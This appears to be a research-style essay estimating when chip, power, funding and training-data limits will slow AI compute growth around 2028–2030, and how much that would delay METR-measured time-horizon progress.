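1.2 × 1.3 ≈ 1.56

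or, as Todd puts it, about 50% a year. New AI chip capacity has recently been growing 2.5 times a year.

Sustaining growth of 2.5 times a year, with a factor of 1.56 coming from other sources, would require AI's share of production to grow 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the share would go from half in October 2026 to the whole in the spring of 2028, about eighteen months later. Phones and computers will keep some of the capacity, so AI chip sales should start to slow somewhat earlier. They could slow much earlier if Patel is right that there is no more capacity to shift.

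Chipmaking machines limit how many chips factories can make in a year. Growth in the stock of chips in data centres would slow more gradually than growth in production, and the stock would still grow about 1.9 times in the first year.

### Checking the figure for ASML

The 20% is the weakest number in the calculation because so much of what has been written about it relies on Patel. Todd bases it on Patel's interview and on a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. Patel's delivery figures do imply it. If deliveries rise evenly to 100 a year, the number of machines in use grows by 20% in 2028 and 17% in 2030. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in AI capacity will slow to 1.25 times a year by 2031, mainly because of EUV machines. It measures capacity in gigawatts, so if computing per watt also rose by a third a year, total computing would grow about 1.7 times a year. But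 Europe 2031 also takes its count of machines from Patel, so it adds little independent support for the 20%.

Epoch AI's 2024 study, which started from TSMC's investment rather than ASML's output, provides better support. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC increased its capital spending by 15% a year and its wafer capacity by 8% a year. If it raised spending by 50% a year to match expected AI demand, the same relationship would give 27% more wafers a year. Epoch AI's own range for the most advanced wafers was 5–20%. If chips also improve by 30% a year, wafer growth of 5% to 27% would multiply compute by 1.4 to 1.7 each year. Todd's 20% is therefore at the optimistic end of Epoch AI's range, but heavy investment could achieve it.

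The industry's own statements confirm the bottleneck but don't establish its size. IO+'s *ASML sees AI influencing every stage* reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, asked on stage whether his company would be the bottleneck and answered that "there is a bottleneck". He said nobody had ever built capacity on this scale at this speed. Semiconductor Engineering's *EUV's Future Looks Even Brighter* says demand for advanced chips already exceeds EUV production capacity and ASML is struggling to fill its orders. Neither article gives a number of machines for 2030.

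Better equipment could make compute grow faster. For simplicity, Patel left out improvements to ASML's machines, although their capabilities have more than doubled since ASML began shipping them roughly a decade ago. A doubling over ten years is 7% a year, which would raise compute growth from 1.56 to about 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that chips would get 44% faster each year, compared with Todd's 30%, which also gives 1.7. But some of that gain comes from putting more silicon into each chip, which uses more wafers, so the lower figure is safer here.

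None of these adjustments comes close to 2.5. Only a very large error in the number of machines would remove the slowdown, but its starting date is less certain. If AI's share of advanced production is a third today, the same calculation puts the start in early 2029 instead of spring 2028.

### Lead times

Scaling could also slow without any particular shortage. In a 2025 post for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue that lead time, the delay between deciding to build computing capacity and being able to use it, grows with the size of the project.

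Their model has three steps. Investors don't know what larger models will earn, so they won't pay for a thousandfold increase all at once. They pay for a smaller increase, wait for the resulting products to reach the market, and decide on the next one when they see the returns. Each increase takes longer than the last, because larger projects run into slower kinds of construction:

| Main constraint | Compute investment by one laboratory | Lead time |
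|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From this table, Edelman and Ho estimate that lead times get about a year longer for every tenfold increase in compute. They assume that OpenAI had about $15 billion of compute in 2025 and that this was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that rate held, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but lengthening lead times would delay it until around 2035.

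The delays accumulate, so they can total five years even though a trillion dollars is less than two orders of magnitude away and each order adds only one year to the lead time. An increase of 2.2 times is about a third of an order of magnitude, so if the first such increase takes a year, each later one takes about four months longer than the one before. Together, these increases run from mid-2025 to late 2034, close to the date in the post.

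The post is inconsistent about its main parameter, the lead time added by each tenfold increase in cost. It uses one year for the headline result, but near the end it says the true figure might be "4 months instead of 8 months". On the reckoning above, eight months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in 2033, and four months would put it in 2032. The table supports the one-year figure, because lead times rise from about zero at $30 million to four and a half years at $300 billion, or about 1.1 years per tenfold increase.

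So far, OpenAI's spending plans exceed the model's projection. The model's growth rate of 2.2 times a year is based on OpenAI's spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Another year of growth at that rate gives $29 billion, and longer lead times would reduce that figure. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. If its compute kept growing threefold a year, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in 2029. The 2.2 rate may already have been too low for a leading laboratory, since it is almost the same as the rate Dean forecast for the whole world's AI compute.

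The argument seems to have gone wrong in its first two steps. Companies committed money well before they saw returns, and by March 2026 Patel put Nvidia's long-term contracts at $90 billion. Builders also beat the lead times for data centres. Edelman and Ho already knew that xAI had finished its first Memphis site in 122 days, but they treated it as an exception.

The last row of the table has held up better, because nobody has found a way to build a leading-edge chip factory in a few months. Long construction times matter little while AI chip production can take over existing factories, but they will matter once it can't. Patel's figures for OpenAI may be an early sign of this, with power tripling in 2026 but only doubling in 2027. Edelman and Ho may have correctly predicted the slowdown but dated it about two years too early.

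### What high revenue could change

One objection, which Todd raises himself, is that shortages raise prices and high prices attract supply. If only a lack of power plants or lithography machines kept AI companies from earning trillions of dollars in revenue, somebody would pay for more of them. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so data centres could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has spent only $150 billion on factories and equipment in the last five years, and AI revenue in the trillions could pay for many times that.

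There is a strong argument that developers could overcome limits on electricity. Epoch AI estimated that paying for all the power plants themselves would add about 20% to the cost of the chips, or about 40% by 2030. Developers could afford that. Many firms can build gas plants or solar farms, and Epoch AI thought suppliers could add 100 GW if they planned three to five years ahead. It therefore considered power the more flexible of the two main limits, although it expected power to constrain scaling first.

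The supply of lithography machines responds much more slowly. Doubling the price of the $1.2 billion worth of machines behind a gigawatt would add little to the $50 billion a laboratory spends on it, but ASML can't quickly make more machines, even at a higher price. The machines' light source comes from San Diego, another major component from Connecticut, and the optics from Zeiss in Germany. Patel says each has its own complicated supply chain, which nobody has yet tried to expand on a large scale. Suppliers who have lived through several booms and busts also tend not to believe forecasts of AI demand, so they don't invest ahead of it.

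Even a large expansion would have a modest effect at first, because so many machines will already be in use, about 600 at the end of 2029 on Patel's figures. If ASML delivered 200 in 2030 instead of 100, the total would rise by a third. With chips improving by 30%, compute production could then grow by a factor of 1.7 that year instead of 1.5. To keep it growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, ASML would have to deliver about 560.

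Todd thinks AI could earn trillions of dollars a year within one to three years if present trends continue, so between 2027 and 2029. Given Edelman and Ho's lead times, a chip factory ordered then would be ready between 2031 and 2034. That is too late to prevent a slowdown around 2028 or 2029, but early enough to shorten it. Chipmakers and their suppliers could have factories ready sooner by expanding before the revenue arrives, but they would risk being left with factories nobody needs.

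## Dating the limits on money and training data

Investors could stop paying for larger training runs before chip factories reach their limits. In 2025, Vladimir Nesov estimated that this would happen by about 2030 unless AI became an enormous commercial success. He also estimated that developers would run out of human-written text around the same time. Companies have since spent far more than he thought they could afford, and developers now rely less on human text.

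### What a training system would cost

Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) starts from the hardware used to train successive generations of models. The cost of each training system includes chips, networking and buildings.

| Year | Chips | Cost | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 Nvidia A100s | – | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
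| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028, at trend | – | $140 billion | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030, at trend | – | $770 billion | – |

From 2022 to 2026, the speed of these systems grew by a factor of about 3.55 a year. Their cost grew by a factor of 2.35 a year, and price-performance improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which accounts for most of the remaining growth in speed. Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible, but he thinks $770 billion is probably not possible unless AI has passed important capability thresholds by then.

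If developers stop increasing what they spend on a system, its compute grows only as fast as price-performance. By 2028, training systems would be about 2,000 times as fast as in 2022. At 1.4 times a year, another 2,000-fold increase would take

ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

or until about 2050. Progress in compute would fall from 0.55 orders of magnitude a year to 0.15.

Nesov's 2030 figure depends heavily on how fast costs grow, a rate he takes from two systems, one of which was still under construction when he wrote. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI found that the hardware cost of the largest AI clusters had been growing by a factor of 1.9 a year. At that rate, Nesov's $4.5 billion in 2024 would grow to about $210 billion in 2030, which is close to Epoch AI's own projection of $200 billion and less than a third of Nesov's. If costs grow at this slower rate, money would run out later.

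### How slow the slow period would be

One commenter on the post replied by counting chips instead of dollars. Training compute grows with the performance of each square millimetre of chip, the area of chips that factories produce, and the share of them that one run uses. The commenter's rates for these match Dean's forecast for AI 2027 and multiply to about 3.4 times a year. Once the share stops growing and factories have no spare capacity left, the commenter expected

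1.3 (production) × 1.2 (performance) = 1.56

times a year. The second 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years instead of 22.6.

In the discussion, Nesov moved most of the way to this figure. He pointed out that the largest technology companies of 2025 could afford to spend three or four times as much as the largest projects of the dot-com boom had cost, after inflation. To allow for similar growth after 2028, he added spending growth of about 1.1 times a year, which brings the total to about 1.55 times a year and the date forward to 2045. He expected the growth to be uneven, with a slump in the early 2030s that would leave many AI companies bankrupt or irrelevant, and then faster growth from a lower base.

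Todd's calculation from lithography machines also gave 1.56. Both figures rest on guesses about how fast chip factories can expand, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The commenter said both factors could easily be 1.2, which would give 1.44, close to Nesov's original rate.

Price-performance could also improve by less than 1.4 times a year. Another commenter argued that better chips require ever more research, so if spending on chips levels off, research budgets will too, and progress will slow. Nesov replied that advances in chipmaking take many years, so research from the 2020s may still improve chips in the 2030s. Cheaper chips would shorten the 22 years, but only once. Nesov estimated that removing Nvidia's profit margin would cut the cost of a system by at most about 60%, which saves less than three years.

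### What companies are spending

When Nesov wrote, he estimated that one of the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year in capital spending. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion between July and September, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year. A $140 billion training system would take about a fifth of that annual total, and Nesov's $770 billion system would take slightly more than all of it. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries of capacity from other companies, so the cut does not indicate a shortage of money.

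These companies used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses brought in, but their spending is reaching the limit of that cash. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon's cash flow for the twelve months to September was minus $42.4 billion, according to Parkiet's Polish report on its results, *Wyniki Amazona poniżej prognoz. Koncern nie zamierza jednak zaciskać pasa*. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the five companies also issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It cites a Bank of America forecast that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would have available. Even $1,163 billion is only about 1.6 times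 what they plan to spend in 2026, so spending growth would already be slowing.

Epoch AI estimates that the four companies' spending is growing 70% a year. At that rate, it would rise from $730 billion to about $2.1 trillion in 2028 and $6.1 trillion, or about a fifth of the current US economy, in 2030. The companies can borrow to cover a gap for a year or two, but nobody will lend trillions of dollars a year to an industry that can't repay them. So Nesov's date of roughly 2029 still looks reasonable if AI revenue disappoints, even though the sums are much larger than he expected.

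### What the laboratories earn

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it had to publish its accounts. The table takes third-quarter compute spending from Epoch AI and its other figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Companies normally have only their full-year accounts audited, so all of these figures should be treated as unaudited.

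| Anthropic, billions of dollars (unaudited) | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | nearly 10 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $0.50 | $1.82 | about $1.70 |

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while its compute costs were four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Serving customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of the year. Most of the rest went to training and research, so Anthropic could probably survive a sharp fall in investment by doing less of both, but its models would then stop scaling.

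The third quarter was weaker. Revenue rose 47%, after growing about two and a half times in the second quarter, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year, slightly faster than Anthropic's compute spending has been growing.

Anthropic's future bills are much larger. The Tech Portal reports that it has signed contracts to buy or lease about $895 billion of capacity, almost all of it computing equipment and data centres, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will average $103 billion a year once the hardware arrives. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments would squeeze the company's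 margins if demand slowed, and its customers can leave at any time.

For now, investors are willing to take the risk. Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported, and suppliers such as Nvidia and Google's parent company put in another $26 billion. With the $131.8 billion Anthropic held at the end of September, the total is about $239 billion, more than enough for the $140 billion system Nesov found borderline plausible.

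Lenders have been willing to finance AI compute too. In November 2025, when Anthropic was earning less than $9 billion a year, it announced $50 billion of data-centre investment. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google's chips, which a company set up for the purpose buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promises to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without such a promise, but charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

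Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The lenders hope to repeat the arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2028. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for a typical one-gigawatt data centre, 20 gigawatts would cost $760 billion. The conclusion holds for the next two years or so, but it is less certain in a slump, because most of this lending relies on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, and a collapse in demand for AI would hurt both companies at the same time as Anthropic.

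OpenAI is a private company, so its figures are less certain. If its planned compute spending of $50 billion for 2026 triples each year, it will spend $450 billion in 2028. OpenAI's revenue passed an annual rate of $25 billion in February 2026 and had been growing 3.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the annual rate would reach about $70 billion by the end of 2026 and $800 billion two years later, easily enough to cover the spending. If it only doubled each year after 2026, it would reach about $280 billion at the end of 2028, and investors would have to cover the remaining $170 billion that year. Epoch AI calls it aggressive to extrapolate the 3.4-fold growth because fast-growing companies tend to slow down.

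### Why this limit depends on capability

Better AI models can end a shortage of money, but they won't end a shortage of lithography machines for at least several years. More capable models attract more customers. Revenue from those customers, and investment from people who expect further growth, pay for larger training runs, which produce more capable models. Nesov's forecast accounts for this, since he expects funding to level off only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success.

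He roughly estimates that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world, like those of today's technology giants, can support spending of around $100 billion a year. AI that did a substantial part of people's jobs would compete for a share of tens of trillions of dollars in wages. Epoch AI calculated that doubling output in a tenth of the tasks that people can do remotely would raise GDP by 1–2%. If revenue keeps growing, developers can see evidence that each investment has paid off before they make the next one.

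It is a mistake to forecast the end of funding separately from the arrival of dangerous AI, because both depend on how fast models improve. If models improve slowly, revenue disappoints and funding ends early, while any danger threshold is still far off. If they improve quickly, funding lasts until chips run short, and the threshold is also closer. Because dangerous capability and a long scaling window tend to go together, there are fewer cases in between than two independent forecasts would suggest.

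Revenue is only loosely connected to dangerous capability, however, because customers pay for usefulness. Software that handles office work could earn hundreds of billions of dollars without coming near a threshold for biological weapons. A model that is very good at breaking into networks may earn little from that ability if its developer restricts access.

Changes in revenue also take time to affect compute. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. If its revenue stalled in 2027, much of the hardware it had already ordered would still arrive in 2028, and its compute growth would slow after that.

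### When the text runs out

Language models learn from tokens, which are short fragments of text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates the stock of public human-written text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and projects that one frontier training run could use all of it before 2030. Training datasets had been growing 2.7 times a year, and the published size of the dataset for Meta's Llama 4 Scout was 40 trillion tokens in 2025. Growing at that rate from 40 trillion, datasets would reach 100 trillion tokens in 2026 and 1,000 trillion in 2028.

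Nesov argues that the shift to sparse models brings the data limit closer. A sparse model passes each token through only a fraction of its parameters. This lets developers train a better model with the same compute, but getting the most out of that compute takes more text for each parameter in use. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, does best with about 40 tokens per parameter, according to Meta's measurements. Nesov cites research from January 2025 suggesting that a model using an eighth of its parameters at a time needs three times as many tokens for each parameter in use, and one using a thirty-second needs six times as many.

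Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and token, so the ideal amount of text is

tokens = √(training compute × tokens per active parameter ÷ 6)

The table applies this to Nesov's training runs for 2026 and 2028.

| Training compute | Dense model | One-eighth of parameters active | One thirty-second active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (2026) | 160 trillion tokens | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
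| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (2028) | 580 trillion tokens | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

A very sparse model in 2028 would need more text than Epoch AI's highest estimate of what exists. Training would still be possible, because a developer short of text could build a denser model, which needs less than half as much, and accept that it would use compute less efficiently.

Developers can also train a model on the same text several times. Nesov cites experiments from 2023 in which about five repetitions worked nearly as well as the same amount of new text, and up to 15 were still somewhat useful. The ideal amount of text doubles when training compute quadruples, so a fivefold increase from repetition supports a little over two years of growth in compute.

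Repeating data may help less with the datasets developers now use. The experiments involved fewer than a trillion tokens, and one commenter suspected that much larger datasets already repeat the same content in different words. A model may learn little more from twenty explanations of the same equation than from ten. Nesov answered that repeating good text can still be better than adding bad text. In the same experiments, training twice on the half of a dataset most similar to Wikipedia worked better than training once on the whole dataset.

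Epoch AI estimates that images, audio and video could increase the public stock of training data tenfold or more and let datasets keep growing until 2030. But it is uncertain how much training on such data improves the abilities people pay for.

### Whether models can make their own data

Reinforcement learning needs much less human text because a model trains on its own attempts at problems. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, from which the model generated trillions of tokens. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day for all purposes, or roughly 36 trillion a year, almost as many as in Llama 4 Scout's whole dataset. Generating and checking an attempt also takes more compute than training on an existing page, so a shortage of text gives developers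 no reason to buy fewer chips.

Researchers dispute what reinforcement learning achieves. As Nesov recounts, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each several attempts at a problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Longer training did not raise that number and sometimes lowered it. On this evidence, reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find occasionally. Another group got comparable results by training models on just 1,000 worked examples, which also suggests that the models already had the ability. If that is all reinforcement learning can do, ordinary training on text determines the limit of what models can do, and running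 out of text matters a great deal.

The ceiling may not be so firm. A model that gets hundreds of attempts will solve some problems by luck, and the researchers examined fairly short training runs of 150 to 450 steps. DeepMind's AlphaZero showed that reinforcement learning can create new abilities when it learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself. Nesov granted this, but in 2025 he saw no public demonstration of it in language models.

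One commenter also described how repeatedly drawing out a model's existing abilities could produce new ones. Suppose training teaches a model to solve on its first attempt problems it used to solve once in a hundred attempts. Its checked solutions can then help train a new base model that starts at this higher level and solves still harder problems once in a hundred attempts. This might work in mathematics and programming, where a program can verify the answers, though each round could add less than the last.

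Evidence from 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning adds something. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) gave proving a substantial new theorem without human help as an example of a task on which scaling had so far brought little improvement. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics. Developers would also be unlikely to devote most of their training compute to reinforcement learning, as Todd thinks they do, if its benefits ended after a few hundred steps. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the underlying models have improved too, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison on closed models. Still, a low ceiling now looks unlikely in mathematics and programming, though it remains possible in fields where answers are hard to check.

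This disagreement hardly matters for some dangers. An attacker can try to break into a network many times, and a program can check whether each attempt worked, so hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning. Training that turned a one-in-a-hundred success into a routine one would be dangerous even if it added no new ability. There is no such quick test for a plan to deceive people over several years.

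### The four limits compared

Chips and money are the limits most likely to slow compute growth before or around 2030. Whichever does so first, compute would then grow by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6 a year. The rates in the table don't multiply together, because the tightest limit at any time sets the pace. The lower figures for electricity show the growth that better energy efficiency alone would provide, using EPRI's estimate of 33–52% a year.

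| Limit | Who dates it | When it takes hold | Growth of compute afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Todd, relying largely on Patel | 2028–2029 | about 1.56× a year for new AI chips |
| Electricity | Epoch AI in 2024 | about 2030, probably later given growth since | no forecast; 1.3–1.5× a year if AI got no additional power at all |
| Money | Nesov | 2027–2029, or later if revenue keeps up | 1.4× a year with flat spending; about 1.55× if spending rises slowly |
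| Human-written text | Epoch AI and Nesov | before 2030 | no direct reduction, but training on text improves models less |

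## Converting slower compute growth into slower progress

If chips or money run short around 2028 to 2030, AI compute will grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year instead of about 4. How much this slows AI progress depends on whether developers can keep finding better methods with less new compute to test them on. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that progress slows in the same proportion as compute growth. By their rule, AI that can do year-long tasks would arrive one to seven years later, depending on how fast AI was improving before the slowdown. The rule would stop holding if AI systems took over enough of the research.

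### How METR measures progress

The calculation needs a measure of capability, and the usual one is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time each task takes a human. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

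In Todd's summary, GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of a few seconds and GPT-4 one of a few minutes. By September 2026 the best models had passed 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its readings unreliable, though their 80% horizon was about three hours. The horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 (3.3 times a year) and has doubled about every four months since (8 times a year). A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts the recent rate at about 10 times a year.

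Some of the measured acceleration comes from a change in the test. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, its estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% and 11% for the newer GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper.

The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, and only METR has the data to check.

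Horizons are also weak evidence of how well AI does messy work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points to data on OpenAI's internal use of AI, in which the length of real research task that its AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. METR's own update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in its full title that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. AI with a year-long horizon can therefore do a well-specified technical task that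 would take a person a year, but it may not be able to replace an employee for a year.

### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues reach their result in four steps. The arithmetic is easiest in doublings per year. Fourfold annual growth is 2 doublings, and 1.5-fold growth is 0.58.

1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute. They estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds 0.454 of a doubling to the horizon, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.
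2. Effective compute grows through more training compute and through better algorithms, so horizon growth = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency).
3. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. Each discovery makes the next one harder to find, so a fixed amount of experimental compute produces slower and slower progress. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if experimental compute keeps growing.
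4. If developers divide their compute between training and experiments in constant shares, both terms in step 2 are proportional to the growth of total compute. So is their sum.

The third step borrows a standard economic model of research. With A for algorithmic efficiency and E for experimental compute,

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ how much extra experiments help. The growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Putting the steps together gives

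horizon growth = 0.454 × (1 + λ/β) × compute growth

Everything in front of compute growth is a constant, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms make compute go 3.5 times further each year, or 1.8 doublings, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37 times. As an illustration, with the 3.5 estimate and compute growing fourfold a year, the horizon grows by 0.454 × (2 + 1.8), or 1.7 doublings a year, which is one every seven months. This matches METR's older trend because they derived the 3.5 from METR's data. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, both terms fall to 29% of their earlier values, and the horizon doubles only every 24 months.

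Step 3 accounts for much of that slowdown. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year regardless of compute, the horizon would still double every 11 months. Some forecasts assume that algorithms will keep improving. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), calculates that better chips and algorithms would make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper each year even if investment in compute grew more slowly. That figure assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year.

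Whitfill and colleagues' comparison of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models is evidence about only the first two steps. One slope fitted both families well even though their algorithms differ, as we would expect if better algorithms simply multiply compute. The comparison doesn't test whether algorithmic progress depends on compute.

In a version of the model where human researchers also matter, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This version uses estimates of labour's importance at OpenAI and assumes a workforce growing 1.6 times a year.

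### The forecast and a worked example

Whitfill and colleagues turned the rule into dates using OpenAI's forecasts of its own compute spending, as reported in September 2025. The forecasts imply that compute will grow close to its historical trend until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A 50% horizon of one month would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than the trend suggests.

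The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon starts further behind, so more of the remaining progress has to happen after compute growth slows. For the same reason, the delays would be longer still if extra compute brings diminishing returns. The Llama and Qwen results hint at diminishing returns, and when the researchers allowed for them, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% grew from two years to seven.

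A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the current doubling time. Suppose that the 80% horizon was three hours in May 2026, and that compute grows fourfold a year until January 2029 and 1.5-fold after that. Each doubling of the horizon then takes

ln 4 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 3.4

times as long as before. Going from 3 hours to 2,000, about a year of work, takes 9.4 doublings. If each takes four months, eight of them happen by January 2029. The other 1.4 take almost 14 months each, so year-long tasks arrive about 19 months later.

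| Illustrative dates for the 80% horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in January 2029 | 770 hours | 71 hours |
| Doubling time after January 2029 | 14 months | 24 months |
| Month-long tasks (167 hours), no slowdown | spring 2028 | September 2029 |
| Month-long tasks, with slowdown | spring 2028 | mid-2031 |
| Year-long tasks (2,000 hours), no slowdown | mid-2029 | late 2031 |
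| Year-long tasks, with slowdown | mid-2030 | 2038 |

The slowdown adds about a year if the doubling time is four months, because most of the progress happens before compute growth slows, but almost seven years if the doubling time is seven months. These dates are too sensitive to the starting point to be read as forecasts. ErnestScribbler considers the possibility that the true horizon in May 2026 was 2.3 times longer or shorter than three hours, an error that could move the mid-2030 date to as early as spring 2029 or as late as the end of 2031.

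### How much progress slows, and how soon

Todd expects a milder effect. He assumes about the same fall in compute growth and estimates that progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If growth in the research workforce also slowed dramatically, the same progress might take five to seven years.

Most of the difference comes from how much human researchers contribute. Under strict proportionality, two years of progress takes 6.8 years, near the top of Todd's range for the case where both slow down. When the model includes labour, the same progress takes about 5.1 years if the workforce keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 each year, and 4.1 years if it triples each year. Todd's three to five years is therefore reasonable as long as companies can keep hiring quickly. He thinks they can until the end of the decade, but probably not much beyond that.

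Progress would also continue at its old pace for a while after compute growth slowed. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* argued that developers need time to learn how to use very large training runs, and that research on existing hardware reaches diminishing returns only gradually. If compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, the commenter expected progress to become obviously slower around 2031 or 2032. A low-confidence guess is that the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding compute and staff.

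Whitfill and colleagues treat the adjustment as immediate because their model takes only months to settle when compute is growing fast. But if growth falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold, the adjustment takes about 3.4 times as long, so several months could become a year or two. That doesn't include the time needed to train and release an AI model.

A lag of this length makes a large difference in the worked example. If horizons keep doubling at the old rate until January 2031, even though compute growth has already slowed, there is no delay in the four-month case. In the seven-month case, year-long tasks arrive in late 2033 instead of 2038, so the delay is two years instead of seven.

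### Faster progress without faster compute growth

The proportional rule has already failed one test. When the doubling time of horizons fell from seven months to four, compute growth should have risen from fourfold to about

4^(7/4) ≈ 11

times a year. Nothing like that happened. OpenAI's total compute, for example, grew about fourfold a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Developers must have started getting more out of each increase in compute, which the model doesn't allow for.

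Reinforcement learning is the most obvious reason. In 2024, developers used a tiny fraction of training compute for it, so for a while they could increase that amount much faster than their total compute. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that horizon growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of training compute. Todd thinks it already does, and that the compute used for it can now grow only as fast as the total. If this explanation is right, the current doubling time will lengthen before any shortage of chips, and the true dates should lie between the two columns of the table.

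But Todd also notes that a new source of progress has appeared every year or two, often just as an old one was running out, and he expects at least one more by 2030. Another source as productive as reinforcement learning could make horizons grow faster again without any change in compute growth. Counting on this during a slowdown would be risky, though, because Todd attributes the pattern to the growing compute and talent devoted to finding new sources.

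OpenAI has also raised its spending forecasts since the paper appeared. That makes the paper's date for the slowdown too early if money is the limit. The higher forecasts matter less if chip production is the limit, because OpenAI would then mostly be taking chips from other buyers.

The rule is a fair guide to how a large fall in compute growth would affect progress if AI research otherwise continued as before. However, AI systems are now changing how that research is done, and the rule is unreliable during such changes.

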